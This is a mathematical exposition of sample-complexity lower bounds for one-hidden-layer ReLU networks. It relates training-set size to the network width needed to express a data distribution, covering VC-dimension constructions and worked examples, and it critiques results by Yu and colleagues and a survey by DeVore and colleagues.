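# Lower bounds on training data from the network width needed to express a distribution

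## Samples, width and the cost of expressing a distribution

Statistical learning theory studies how many examples a learning algorithm needs before its predictions on new cases become reliable. A lower bound is a number of examples below which an algorithm can fail in a precisely defined way. One family of lower bounds, for neural networks that sort inputs into two classes, relates the number of examples to the size of the network needed to represent the labelling rule behind the data. A few hidden units can represent some rules exactly, while other rules need thousands. These bounds address whether a rule that only a large network can represent also requires a large training set.

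Some data distributions need a number of training examples at least proportional to the width of the smallest network that fits them. A much weaker bound holds for every distribution, which is that if only an extremely wide network fits it, learning it takes at least a few examples. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) proved results of both kinds for networks with one hidden layer in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*. The first kind is a worst-case bound, which shows that at least one distribution in a family needs a given number of samples, while an every-distribution bound shows this for all of them. Anyone with a particular data set would prefer an every-distribution bound, because a worst-case bound leaves open whether that data set is one of the hard ones.

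### Labelled data and the separation condition

Here, a distribution is a probability law D over pairs (x, y). The input x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, so it lies in the cube [0,1]^n, and the label y is +1 or −1. For example, x could be the pixels of a greyscale picture, and y could be +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if not. The learner receives N independent draws from D and has no other access to D.

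As a running one-dimensional example, let x be uniform on the two intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, with label −1 on the lower interval and +1 on the upper one. Any two inputs with different labels are then at least 0.2 apart. Yu and colleagues require every distribution they consider to have some positive distance r, however small, such that inputs with different labels are always at least r apart.

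The condition excludes noisy labels, where the same x can come with either y. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, call such a condition permissive because, they argue, it fails only where one sample could belong to both classes. The condition can also fail when every input has a single label. If x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the label changes at 0.5, inputs with opposite labels come arbitrarily close to each other. The argument does hold for data of finite precision, such as pixels with 256 levels, because only finitely many inputs exist, so some smallest distance separates the classes unless an input carries both labels.

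The accuracy of a classifier F on D is the probability that the sign of F(x) equals y for a fresh example, and its error is one minus the accuracy. In the two-interval example, a classifier that always outputs +1 has accuracy 0.5.

### Networks, confidence and cost

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function σ. The most common choice is ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer of width W adds up W such units:

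F(x) = a_1·σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_W·σ(w_W·x + b_W) + b_0

Each w_i is a list of n weights, and each a_i and b_i is a single number, so the network has W(n + 2) + 1 parameters. H_W(n) is the class of all such networks with n inputs, ReLU activation and every parameter between −1 and 1. A wider class contains every narrower one, since setting a unit's output weight to zero removes the unit.

The limit on the parameters has little effect on which labellings a ReLU network can produce, because dividing all the a_i, w_i and b_i of the hidden units by a number A, and b_0 by A², divides the output by A² and leaves its sign unchanged. The output does get smaller, so the definition of fit includes a margin. Yu and colleagues say that H_W(n) expresses D with confidence c if some network in the class satisfies y·F(x) ≥ c with probability 1 over draws from D.

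In the two-interval example, W identical units can compute F(x) = W·ReLU(x − 0.4) − W/10 for any W up to 10. The output is −W/10 on the whole lower interval and at least W/10 on the upper one, so the confidence is W/10. No network of width W reaches higher confidence, because confidence c requires the output to change by at least 2c between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. Each unit's output changes by at most 0.2 over that gap, so the network's output changes by at most 0.2W. In n dimensions, the same calculation shows that a network needs width at least 2c/(r√n) to reach confidence c on a distribution with oppositely labeled points within distance r of each other.

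The expressive cost W_0 of a distribution is the smallest width at which some network in the class classifies it perfectly. When a theorem fixes a confidence c, W_0 is the smallest width at which some network attains that confidence. The two-interval distribution needs 1 unit at confidence 0.1 and 10 units at confidence 1.

### Why the cost is finite

Yu and colleagues prove in four steps that every distribution meeting the separation condition has a finite cost, even when the two classes wind around each other in complicated ways. For each such distribution, some width W and some c > 0 exist such that H_W(n) expresses it with confidence c.

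1. Because the classes are a positive distance apart, there is a continuous function f on the cube that equals +1 on every positive input and −1 on every negative one. If d₊(x) and d₋(x) are the distances from x to the two classes, the function (d₋ − d₊)/(d₋ + d₊) will do. Separation keeps the denominator away from zero.
2. George Cybenko's universal approximation theorem of 1989 covers activation functions that rise continuously from 0 to 1. With such an activation, some network with one hidden layer stays within 0.1 of f everywhere on the cube, so y·F(x) is at least 0.9 on all the data.
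3. The difference ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is an activation function of this type. Two ReLU units therefore replace each unit of Cybenko's network, at the price of doubling the width.
4. If the largest parameter A exceeds 1, the rescaling described above brings all parameters into range and leaves a confidence of 0.9/A².

The argument proves existence but gives no figure for W. Ghosal and colleagues do obtain figures, using a ReLU layer with random weights. They show that for any two bounded sets a positive distance apart, if the layer is wide enough, a single linear function of its outputs very probably separates them. If a random layer succeeds with positive probability, a suitable network exists, so the width they derive is an upper limit on what is needed (after the same rescaling), though a loose one. For 100 points in the three-dimensional unit ball, with the classes at least 0.5 apart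 and a 99% chance of success, their formula gives about 4.8 million units. Yet 99 units are always enough for 100 points, because one can project the points onto a line where no two coincide and fit a piecewise-linear function through the labels. Their first formula also grows exponentially with the input dimension. A second formula replaces the dimension with a measure of the data's geometric extent.

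### A cost relative to a class of networks

The width needed to express a distribution depends on which class of networks is allowed. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies networks that add m digits, each from 0 to p − 1, and output the sum modulo p. The network receives only the number of times each digit occurs. With sine activation, two hidden units represent this rule exactly for any m. A ReLU network needs a width of at least (m − p)/(p + 2), which comes to 83 units for a thousand decimal digits. These networks fall outside H_W(n) because the task has p classes and the weights are unrestricted, but the example still shows that the same data can require very different widths in different classes of networks.

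The width needed can also depend on depth. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, constructs functions of d inputs that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute with a width polynomial in d. Any network with one hidden layer and a width of up to 2^d/(2d), which is about 18 million for d = 30, has a squared error of at least 1/24 on them. Safran proves the same kind of gap for each further layer. These theorems concern the approximation of real-valued functions and rely on inputs spread over exponentially large distances (or, equivalently, on exponentially steep functions), so they do not transfer directly to classification on the unit cube. They do show that a rule can have a high cost for networks with one hidden layer without being complicated for every architecture. A cost always depends on both the distribution and the class of networks. Where no class is named, the class is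 H_W(n).

### Training, and how many samples are enough

Yu and colleagues model training as empirical risk minimisation, which selects, from all networks of the chosen width, one with the lowest total loss on the training examples. Their loss is the cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−y·F(x))). It is 0.69 when the output is 0, about 0.13 when the output is 2 with the correct sign, and about 2.13 when it is 2 with the wrong sign. Because the loss keeps falling as correct outputs grow, scaling up a network that classifies every training example correctly would always lower its loss. The limit on the parameters prevents this and guarantees that a minimum exists. The model is an idealisation, since practical training by gradient descent only approaches such a minimum.

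An empirical risk minimiser may mislabel some training examples, because a narrow network can sometimes reach a lower training loss by getting an outlier wrong. It also may not be unique, since two networks that agree on the training inputs have the same training loss even if they differ elsewhere. A guarantee for empirical risk minimisation therefore holds only if every minimiser is accurate.

The width W of the trained network is a free choice, whereas the cost W_0 is a property of the data. In the two-interval example, W_0 is 1 even if the trained network has a thousand units. If W is smaller than W_0, no network of width W is a perfect classifier, so no amount of data will produce one. If W is larger, perfect classifiers exist, and the question is whether N examples are enough to find one or come close. The two lower bounds of Yu and colleagues are stated in terms of W_0 and hold for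 every W.

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number N of training examples needed to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition must allow some error because a random sample can miss rare kinds of input, and some probability of failure because an unlucky sample can consist of the same point repeated. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) work out the simple case of classifiers on the line that give one label below a cut-off and the other label above it. The error can exceed ε only if the sample misses a stretch of probability ε directly to the left or right of the true cut-off. Each miss has probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN), so the probability of at least one miss is at most 2e^(−εN), and ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough to bring this down to δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 106 examples.

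The figure of 106 samples holds for every distribution of inputs on the line. Textbooks usually define the sample complexity of a class this way, as the number of samples that works for every distribution the class can classify perfectly. This number covers the worst case, so a single distribution may need far fewer.

### Shattering and the VC-dimension

How freely the members of a class can label points determines the class's sample complexity. A class shatters a set of points if, for every assignment of +1 and −1 to those points, some member of the class produces that assignment. The VC-dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

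Half-planes are the standard example, and the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* works through it. A straight line divides the plane, and points on one side get +1 and the rest −1. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings. Two of these give all three points the same label, and the other six give one point a different label from the other two. A line can produce all eight, so half-planes shatter the three points.

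No set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no half-plane can give it −1 and the corners +1, because any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane can give one diagonal pair +1 and the other −1, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. If three or more of the points lie on a line, a point between two others cannot have a different label from both. The VC-dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. Three points on one line cannot be shattered either, but the definition requires only one set of three points that can be.

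Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC-dimension n + 1. They shatter the set containing the origin, with label y_0, and the n points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, with labels y_1 to y_n, because the function y_1·x_1 + … + y_n·x_n + y_0/2 has the right sign at each point. No set of n + 2 points can be shattered, because Radon's theorem guarantees a split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane separates overlapping hulls. A ReLU network of width 1 has the same VC-dimension, because the sign of its output changes across at most one hyperplane.

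The VC-dimension d of a class almost completely determines its sample complexity. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) restates the classical result that, up to constant factors, the number of examples needed to reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution the class can classify perfectly lies between (d + log(1/δ))/ε and (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Sauer's lemma limits what a class can do on sets larger than its VC-dimension. On any m points, a class of VC-dimension d produces at most

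C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different labellings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. For m ≥ d this sum is at most (em/d)^d, with e ≈ 2.718. Ten points have 1,024 conceivable labellings. For half-planes, with d = 3, the lemma allows at most 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of them, and the simpler formula gives 744. As m grows, the number of conceivable labellings doubles with each new point, while the number that the class can produce grows only like m^d.

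The lemma applies to the hidden units of a ReLU network because each unit is on in a half-space and off outside it. A unit's activation pattern is the set of training points on which it is on. For N training points, with N at least n + 1, the lemma with d = n + 1 shows that there are at most (eN/(n + 1))^(n+1) different patterns, however many units the network has. The every-distribution bound comes from comparing this number with W_0.

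## How many points a network of a given width can label in every way

The worst-case bound on samples places its hard distribution on a set of points that H_W(n) shatters, so a larger shattered set gives a stronger bound. For width 1, the largest such set has n + 1 points. For larger widths, its size grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs times the width, with an additional logarithmic factor when there are four or more inputs.

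### One input

The graph of a ReLU network with a single input is a line with bends. Each hidden unit adds at most one bend, at the input where it switches on or off, so a network of width W has at most W + 1 straight pieces. The output can change sign at most once on each piece, so it changes sign at most W + 1 times. Alternating labels on W + 3 points require W + 2 changes, so no network of width W can produce them, and the VC-dimension is at most W + 2.

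It is also at least W + 1, because a network of width W can fit any labels on any W + 1 points on the line. The constant b_0 equals the label of the leftmost point, and each of the W gaps between neighbouring points contains one bend. The slope after each bend is chosen so that the output reaches the next label at the next point. Each unit is zero to the left of its bend, so it does not change the output at earlier points.

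DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, a survey, give the VC-dimension for one input as exactly W + 1. That is right for widths 1 and 2 and wrong from width 3 on. Consider the width-3 network

F(x) = −13 + 8·ReLU(x) − 7·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(4 − x)

At the inputs −1, 0, 1, 4 and 7, the network's outputs are 2, −1, 4, −2 and 1, so their signs alternate across the five points. Reversing the signs of b_0 and the output weights produces the opposite alternation. Every other labelling of five points changes sign at most three times from left to right, and three bends are enough to produce those changes. Networks of width 3 can therefore shatter five points, which is W + 2.

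If all units switch on from left to right, the output is flat to the left of the first bend, so that piece cannot contribute a sign change. A unit that faces the other way, such as ReLU(4 − x), gives that piece a slope. The survey's proof is wrong because it removes the unit with the rightmost bend and treats the two directions as mirror images, but removing a left-facing unit changes the output at all points to the left of its bend. When units can face either way, the slopes of the pieces must satisfy an equation. This equation has no solution with alternating slopes for one or two units, but always has one for three or more. The VC-dimension of H_W(1) is therefore 2 for W = 1, 3 for W = 2 and W + 2 for every larger width.

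### Slabs around groups of points

With n inputs, one unit can account for the labels of about n points. Eric Baum showed this in 1988 for threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) describes his construction, which works for any N points in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than n of them. Points drawn at random from the cube satisfy this with probability 1.

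1. Take the label that occurs less often. At most N/2 points carry it.
2. Split these points into groups of n, with a smaller last group if necessary. Through each group runs a hyperplane that contains no other data point.
3. Shift a copy of the hyperplane slightly to either side. If the shift is small enough, the slab between the two copies contains the group and nothing else from the data.
4. Assign one threshold unit to each of the two copies, with output weights +1 and −1. Their sum is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside it.
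5. Add up all the slabs and subtract 1/2. The result is positive on the rarer label and negative on the other one. If the rarer label is −1, reverse all the signs.

The network uses 2⌈N/(2n)⌉ units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A network with an even number W of units can therefore shatter any nW points in general position. For n = 10 and W = 1,000, that is 10,000 points. At most 5,000 of them have the rarer label, so they form at most 500 groups of ten, and each group takes two units. This network has 12,001 parameters, so it can fit nearly one arbitrary label per parameter.

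In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) used the construction to prove a lower bound of 2⌊W/2⌋·n on the VC-dimension of threshold networks with one hidden layer (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). They also treated inputs made of zeros and ones, which are not in general position because half the corners of the cube lie on the face where the first coordinate is 0. For a random sample of corners, about 2N/n units suffice with high probability, twice as many as for points in general position. Because that theorem contains the factor 1 − 10/ln n, it gives no guarantee for n below about 22,000.

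ReLU units cannot jump from 0 to 1, so the slab needs another form. Bubeck and colleagues build it from four units, and in their version the network takes any desired real value at each of the n points in the slab. Fitting N real values this way takes 4⌈N/n⌉ units, so 1,000 units with ten inputs can fit 2,500 of them. If only the sign matters, three units per group are enough. With s for the signed distance from the hyperplane and τ for a small width, the function

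ReLU(s + τ) − 2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − τ)

is a tent that has height τ on the hyperplane and vanishes at distance τ and beyond. Since only the rarer label needs tents, W ReLU units shatter any 2n⌊W/3⌋ points in general position, which comes to 6,660 points in the example. For 100 points in three dimensions, the same count replaces the 99 units of the previous section with 51 (17 groups of three units), provided that the points are in general position.

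### Points chosen to suit the network

A class has VC-dimension at least n if it can shatter even one set of n points, and a well-chosen set can be larger than a random one. Suppose 2W + 1 points lie on a circle in the plane. Any selection of them forms at most W runs of neighbouring points, because at least one unselected point lies between each run and the next. A half-plane can separate any single run from the other points, so unions of W half-planes shatter the whole set.

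DeVore and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can imitate such a union with one unit per half-space. If the half-spaces are the sets where w_j·x + b_j ≥ 0, the sum of the terms ReLU(w_j·x + b_j + ε) is positive on every point in the union and, for a small enough ε, zero on the other data points. Subtracting a positive constant smaller than ε makes the zero outputs negative and keeps the others positive. A network of width W with two inputs therefore shatters at least 2W + 1 points, more than the W + 1 that the survey lists for two and three inputs.

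In any even dimension n, the counterpart of the circle is the closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos(nθ/2), sin(nθ/2). A hyperplane can cross this curve at any n chosen places and nowhere else. This is because a linear function along the curve is a trigonometric polynomial of degree n/2, which can have any n zeros. One half-space then picks out n/2 runs, W half-spaces pick out nW/2, and W ReLU units shatter nW + 1 points. With ten inputs and 1,000 units, that is 10,001 points, so the loss from switching to ReLU disappears. If n is odd, the network can ignore one input and still shatter (n − 1)W + 1 points.

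Anselm Blumer and three co-authors proved in 1989 that the VC-dimension of unions of W half-spaces is at most of order nW log W, and that in the plane it is exactly 2W + 1. Many researchers expected order nW in general, and some papers wrongly treated this as established. In *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018), Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa proved that the log W factor is necessary in four or more dimensions. According to *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025), this resolved the problem after thirty years.

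Their proof starts from a family of axis-parallel boxes in n/2 dimensions, given by an earlier lemma. For any selection of boxes from the family, there is a set of at most W points such that every selected box contains at least one of them and no other box in the family contains any. The proof then exchanges the roles of boxes and points. Each box becomes a point in n dimensions, whose coordinates are the box's lower ends and the reciprocals of its upper ends. Each point q in the set becomes a box with one corner at the origin, which contains exactly the points that came from boxes containing q.

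Each corner box can now be replaced by a half-space. The boxes depend only on the order of the coordinate values, so we can stretch each axis until every value is more than n times the one before it. If the corner box has sides b_1 to b_n, the half-space x_1/b_1 + … + x_n/b_n ≤ n then contains the same data points. Every term is at most 1 for a point inside the box, so the sum is at most n, while a data point outside the box has at least one term above n, so its sum exceeds n. Any selection from the family can therefore be made with a union of at most W half-spaces.

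The family has on the order of nW log W members. For n = 10 and W = 1,024, it has 14,336, compared with 10,241 points for the curve. The logarithm brings only a modest gain at this size, but the gain grows with the width.

### An upper limit

A network of width W can label at most order nW log W points in every way, however the points are arranged. The proof counts the labellings that the network can produce on m points, starting with the activation patterns of its hidden units. By Sauer's lemma, each hidden unit has at most (em/(n + 1))^(n+1) patterns on the m points, so all W units together have at most (em/(n + 1))^((n+1)W).

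With all the patterns fixed, the output on each of the m points is b_0 plus the sum of a_i·(w_i·x + b_i) over the units that are switched on. This is linear in the products a_i·w_i and a_i·b_i, which have n + 1 entries per unit, so each labelling comes from a half-space in (n + 1)W dimensions. Such half-spaces have VC-dimension D = (n + 1)W + 1, so Sauer's lemma again gives at most (em/D)^D labellings for each combination of patterns.

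To shatter the m points, the network must produce all 2^m labellings, so 2^m can be no larger than the product of the two counts. For n = 10 and W = 1,000, this inequality fails once m reaches 240,000. In general, m can be at most of order nW log W, which matches the half-space construction. The VC-dimension of H_W(n) is therefore of order nW log W for every n ≥ 4. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. In the example, the best construction here shatters about 10,000 points, and the upper bound is about 24 times as high. For two or three inputs, the survey by DeVore and colleagues leaves even the order open, because its lower bounds for those cases lack the logarithm.

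Baum and Haussler had already used such counting to bound the VC-dimension of threshold networks of any depth. A network with P weights and thresholds and U units, including the output, has VC-dimension below 2P·log₂(eU), or about 274,000 in the example. They did not know whether the logarithm in their sample sizes was avoidable. Threshold units can also represent unions of half-spaces, so for one hidden layer and at least four inputs, the VC-dimension does contain a logarithmic factor.

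### Weights between −1 and 1

The constructions above need large weights to make thin slabs, whereas H_W(n) allows no parameter larger than 1 in absolute value. For ReLU networks, this restriction does not reduce the VC-dimension. The rescaling from the previous section brings every parameter into range without changing the sign of the network's output, so the restricted class shatters exactly the same sets as the unrestricted one. Requiring the points to lie in the unit cube does not reduce the VC-dimension either, since one can shift and shrink the data and adjust the weights to compensate.

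The price is confidence. In the width-3 example, replace the five inputs by 0, 1/8, 1/4, 5/8 and 1. The network becomes

F(x) = −13 + 8·ReLU(8x − 1) − 7·ReLU(8x − 2) + 3·ReLU(5 − 8x)

with the same five outputs. The largest parameter in a hidden unit is 8, so the rescaling divides the outputs by 8² = 64, and the smallest of them drops from 1 to 1/64. A distribution on these points with alternating labels has cost 3 if any positive confidence will do, but this network does not show that it has cost 3 at confidence 1.

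Bubeck and colleagues measure a network's total weight by summing |a_i| times the length of the vector (w_i, b_i) over its units. For N random points on the unit sphere with random labels, their slab network has a total weight of at least order N²/√n. Another construction in the same paper fits such data approximately with a total weight of about √N, which is close to the minimum.

Rescaling works because ReLU(t/A) equals ReLU(t)/A, which is not true of most other activation functions. Without a limit on the weights, W units with any continuous activation that is not a polynomial can fit any W points, so the VC-dimension is at least W. Huang and Li note that even a single sine unit can shatter arbitrarily large sets if the inputs are unbounded integers.

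### What depth changes

With one hidden layer and at least four inputs, the number of points is of order P log W, where P is the number of parameters. More layers raise it. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest possible VC-dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of P·L·log(P/L) and P·L·log P. These bounds have the same order unless L is almost as large as P.

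The upper bound extends the counting argument above. Working layer by layer, Bartlett and colleagues divide the space of parameters into regions within which each unit is on for the same data points. Whether a unit in a deeper layer is on depends on all the parameters up to that layer, so the count includes the same parameters up to L times, which produces the factor L.

The lower bound comes from storing labels in the digits of the weights. Each input encodes a pair (j, i), with j from 1 to k and i from 1 to m. The network has k parameters, each a binary fraction with m digits, and the i-th digit of the j-th parameter is the label of the pair (j, i). The first layer selects the j-th parameter, the following layers extract its digits one at a time, and the network then outputs the i-th digit. Since the digits can be chosen freely, the network shatters all k·m pairs.

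In the simplest version this takes k + 32m + 2 parameters and 5m + 3 layers. With k = 3,200 and m = 100, a network with 6,402 parameters and 503 layers shatters 320,000 points. Its input has 3,300 coordinates. With the same number of inputs and parameters, a fully connected network with one hidden layer can have only one hidden unit, so it shatters 3,301 points. If k and m both grow in proportion to the number of parameters P, the number of points grows like P², and no ReLU network can exceed that order. A narrow network can reach it, since DeVore and colleagues obtain on the order of L² points with a fixed width and L layers.

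This lower-bound construction has at least eight layers, so it does not cover a network with a single hidden layer. This matters because Yu and colleagues' worst-case bound for H_W(n) uses a count of order nW, for which they cite Bartlett and colleagues. The count is correct as a lower bound, since the points on the closed curve already give that many, but for n of at least four it is too low by a logarithmic factor.

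Memorising is a stronger requirement than shattering, because the network must be able to fit any labels on every set of N points, not just on one favourable set. For deep networks, though, the two require nearly the same number of parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit any labels on any N points that keep a minimum distance from each other. Their network has width 12 and a depth of about √N. The input dimension must not exceed order √N, because the first layer needs a weight for each input coordinate. Fewer than order √N parameters cannot be enough, since P parameters shatter at most order P² points.

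Vardi and colleagues' network projects the points onto a line, where they remain distinct, and cuts the line into intervals. For a million points, it uses about 4,500 intervals of about 220 points each. For every interval, one long integer encodes the positions of its points and another encodes their labels. Given an input, the network retrieves the two integers for the input's interval, compares the input with each position in turn until one matches, and outputs the corresponding label. If the network is limited to L layers, the same method needs about N/L parameters to label N points.

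The √N construction needs the minimum distance, since fitting every set of N points in general position takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters at any depth, as Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997. It also needs weights of roughly √N bits. If each of P parameters has B bits and the architecture is fixed, at most 2^(PB) different networks exist, so they cannot shatter more than PB points. With 32-bit parameters, the limit is 32 points per parameter.

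The table lists the counts by the measure of cost they use. "Order" leaves out constant factors.

| Network | Cost measure | Points it can shatter |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, one input | width W ≥ 3 | exactly W + 2 |
| One hidden threshold layer, n inputs | width W | at least 2⌊W/2⌋·n |
| One hidden ReLU layer, n even | width W | at least nW + 1 |
| One hidden ReLU layer, n ≥ 4 | width W | order nW log W |
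| ReLU, L layers, L far below P | P parameters | up to order P·L·log P |
| ReLU, any depth | P parameters | up to order P² |
| Any fixed architecture | P parameters of B bits | at most PB |

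## Why some distribution of a given cost defeats every learner with too few samples

If a class of networks shatters a set of points, it can produce every labelling of those points, so the labels of some points need not reveal anything about the labels of the others. A learner that has seen only some of the points may have to guess the labels of the rest. The worst-case bound comes from counting how many points remain unseen after N samples.

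### Guessing on unseen points

Suppose H_{W_0}(n) shatters k points in the cube. Two steps produce a random distribution on them.

1. Flip a fair coin for each point and keep the result as the point's label.
2. Let D put probability 1/k on each point, together with its label.

Each of the 2^k possible outcomes of the coin flips meets the separation condition because there are finitely many points. The class shatters these points, so for each outcome some network of width W_0 classifies D perfectly.

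The learner receives N draws from D. It may know the k points in advance, know that they are equally likely, and have unlimited computing time. Its prediction for any point missing from the sample is still wrong with probability 1/2, because that point's label is a coin flip independent of everything the learner has seen.

All N draws miss a given point with probability (1 − 1/k)^N. This is also the expected share of unseen points, so the learner's expected error is at least

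½ · (1 − 1/k)^N

With k = 100 points and N = 50 samples, about 60% of the points remain unseen, and the expected error is at least 30%. With 100 samples, as many as there are points, the expected error is still at least 18% because many draws repeat earlier ones. It can fall below 5% only with at least 230 samples.

### From an average to one fixed distribution

The 30% is an average over both random labels and random samples, whereas a lower bound on sample complexity concerns a fixed distribution. Averaging over the samples first gives each of the 2^100 labellings its own expected error. The mean of these errors is at least 30%, so at least one labelling has an expected error of 30% or more, and that labelling gives a single bad distribution. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* attributes this technique to Paul Erdős. The technique proves that a bad labelling exists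 without identifying one.

Sample complexity also involves a probability of failure δ, so one more step is necessary. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, use the fact that an error can never exceed 1. If a learner's error is above ε with probability at most δ, its expected error is at most ε(1 − δ) + δ. On the other hand, N draws leave at least k − N points unseen, so the expected error on some labelling is at least (k − N)/(2k). Both can be true only if

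N ≥ k · (1 − 2(ε(1 − δ) + δ))

For k = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 7,100. With fewer samples, for every learner there is some labelling on which its error exceeds 5% with probability greater than 10%.

### The bound in terms of width

Yu and colleagues apply this idea to expressive cost by setting k equal to the VC-dimension of H_{W_0}(n). Their theorem states that for any n, W and W_0, there is a distribution D with two properties:

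- Some network of width W_0 classifies D perfectly.
- If N ≤ k(1 − 4ε − δ), then with probability 1 − δ over the sample, some empirical risk minimiser of width W has accuracy below 1 − ε.

With ten inputs and W_0 = 1,000, the points on the closed curve from the previous section already give k of at least 10,001. If we round k to 10,000 and keep ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem implies that 7,000 samples are too few, which is almost the same as the older bound.

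The bound holds for every W because the training samples give no information about the unseen labels, however many hidden units the network has.

Yu and colleagues prove this by counting labellings instead of averaging errors. For a fixed set of sampled points, two labellings that agree on those points produce the same training set and therefore the same minimisers. If the two labellings differ on more than 2εk points, no network can have error at most ε on both, because it would mislabel more than εk points under at least one of them. Among labellings that agree on the sample, those on which training succeeds must therefore differ from each other on at most 2εk points. There are too few of them for training to succeed on every labelling with probability 1 − δ.

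In a corollary for ReLU networks, Yu and colleagues replace k with a number of order nW_0. When n is even, the curve construction gives an explicit constant, and N ≤ (nW_0 + 1)(1 − 4ε − δ) samples are too few.

The condition N ≤ k(1 − 4ε − δ) is also stricter than necessary, because it counts all N draws as hitting different points. In the example with k = 10,000, a sample of 20,000 draws leaves about 1,350 points unseen. The learner guesses about 680 of them wrong, but an error of 5% allows only 500. The number of wrong guesses typically varies by about 25, so a learner with 20,000 samples fails almost every time. The expected error drops below 5% after about k·ln(1/(2ε)) ≈ 23,000 samples.

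### How often the learner fails

The theorem as printed states a failure probability of at least 1 − δ, but its proof shows only that the probability exceeds δ. For δ = 0.01, the proof guarantees a failure probability above 1%, not the stated 99%.

The gap comes from the assumption that begins the proof by contradiction. To prove the theorem this way, one would have to assume that the learner succeeds with probability more than δ on every distribution. Yu and colleagues instead assume that it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution. Their contradiction therefore shows only that the learner fails with probability above δ on some distribution.

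The stronger claim is nevertheless true when k is large enough, and Hoeffding's inequality proves it.

1. If N ≤ k(1 − 4ε − δ), the number u of unseen points is at least 4εk, whatever the draws.
2. The number of wrong guesses on these points behaves like the number of heads in u tosses of a fair coin, which is u/2 on average. To reach error ε, the learner can afford at most εk wrong guesses, and εk is at most u/4.
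3. By Hoeffding's inequality, u tosses give u/4 heads or fewer with probability at most e^(−u/8), which is at most e^(−εk/2).
4. This is at most δ as soon as k ≥ (2/ε)·ln(1/δ).

The probability in the third step is again an average over labellings, so the learner does no better than that average on at least one labelling. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the condition is k ≥ 93. With k = 10,000, the learner succeeds with probability at most e^(−250).

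The theorem needs some condition on k to cover arbitrary learners. Take two points and one sample, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.3, so that the theorem's condition allows N up to 1.32. Suppose the learner guesses that the second point has the same label as the first if it sees the first, and that the first has the opposite label to the second if it sees the second. Exactly one of these guesses is right on each of the four labellings, so the learner fails with probability 0.5 on every labelling, below the 0.7 that a version of the theorem for arbitrary learners would require.

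### Some minimisers, or all of them

Yu and colleagues state informally in their introduction that, with too few samples, any network that minimises the empirical risk generalises poorly. Their formal theorem proves only that at least one such network does. The difference matters because another minimiser may happen to match the hidden labels.

The guessing argument cannot rule out such a lucky minimiser, because it applies to a learner that chooses its network using the training set alone. Picking the lucky minimiser would require knowing the hidden labels.

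The argument does support a claim between the two versions. It covers learners that use randomness, so the learner can choose among the minimisers at random, with any probabilities fixed in advance. For some labelling, the chosen minimiser then fails with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the random choice. So most minimisers, weighted by those probabilities, fail on most samples.

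The corollary for ReLU networks also differs from the theorem in stating that some minimiser fails for all data sets of size N, rather than with probability 1 − δ. The theorem does not imply this, because minimisers could still succeed on a small fraction of samples. A separate counting argument proves the claim for smaller N. For ε = 0.05 and N = k/10, there are at most 2^(0.49k) different data sets to consider, since the order of the examples does not affect the training loss. For each data set, a minimiser chosen in advance reaches 95% accuracy on at most a fraction 2^(−0.62k) of the labellings. These fractions sum to less than 1 over all data sets, so there is at least one labelling on which every data set of that size has a failing minimiser. With k = 10,000, this covers samples of up to 1,000, compared with 7,000 for the probabilistic version.

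### How costly the bad distribution is

The theorem's first property guarantees that the required width is at most W_0, but it could be much smaller. For example, one of the 2^k labellings gives every point the label +1, and a network with a single hidden unit expresses it. Yet Yu and colleagues describe the result as applying to distributions that require width W_0. Justifying this description requires showing that some bad labelling also needs a large width.

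For n = 10, the counting argument from the previous section shows that networks of width 50 can produce fewer than 2^9,300 of the 2^10,001 possible labellings of 10,001 points. Fewer than one labelling in 2^700 therefore has a cost of 50 or less, and almost all labellings have a cost between 51 and 1,000.

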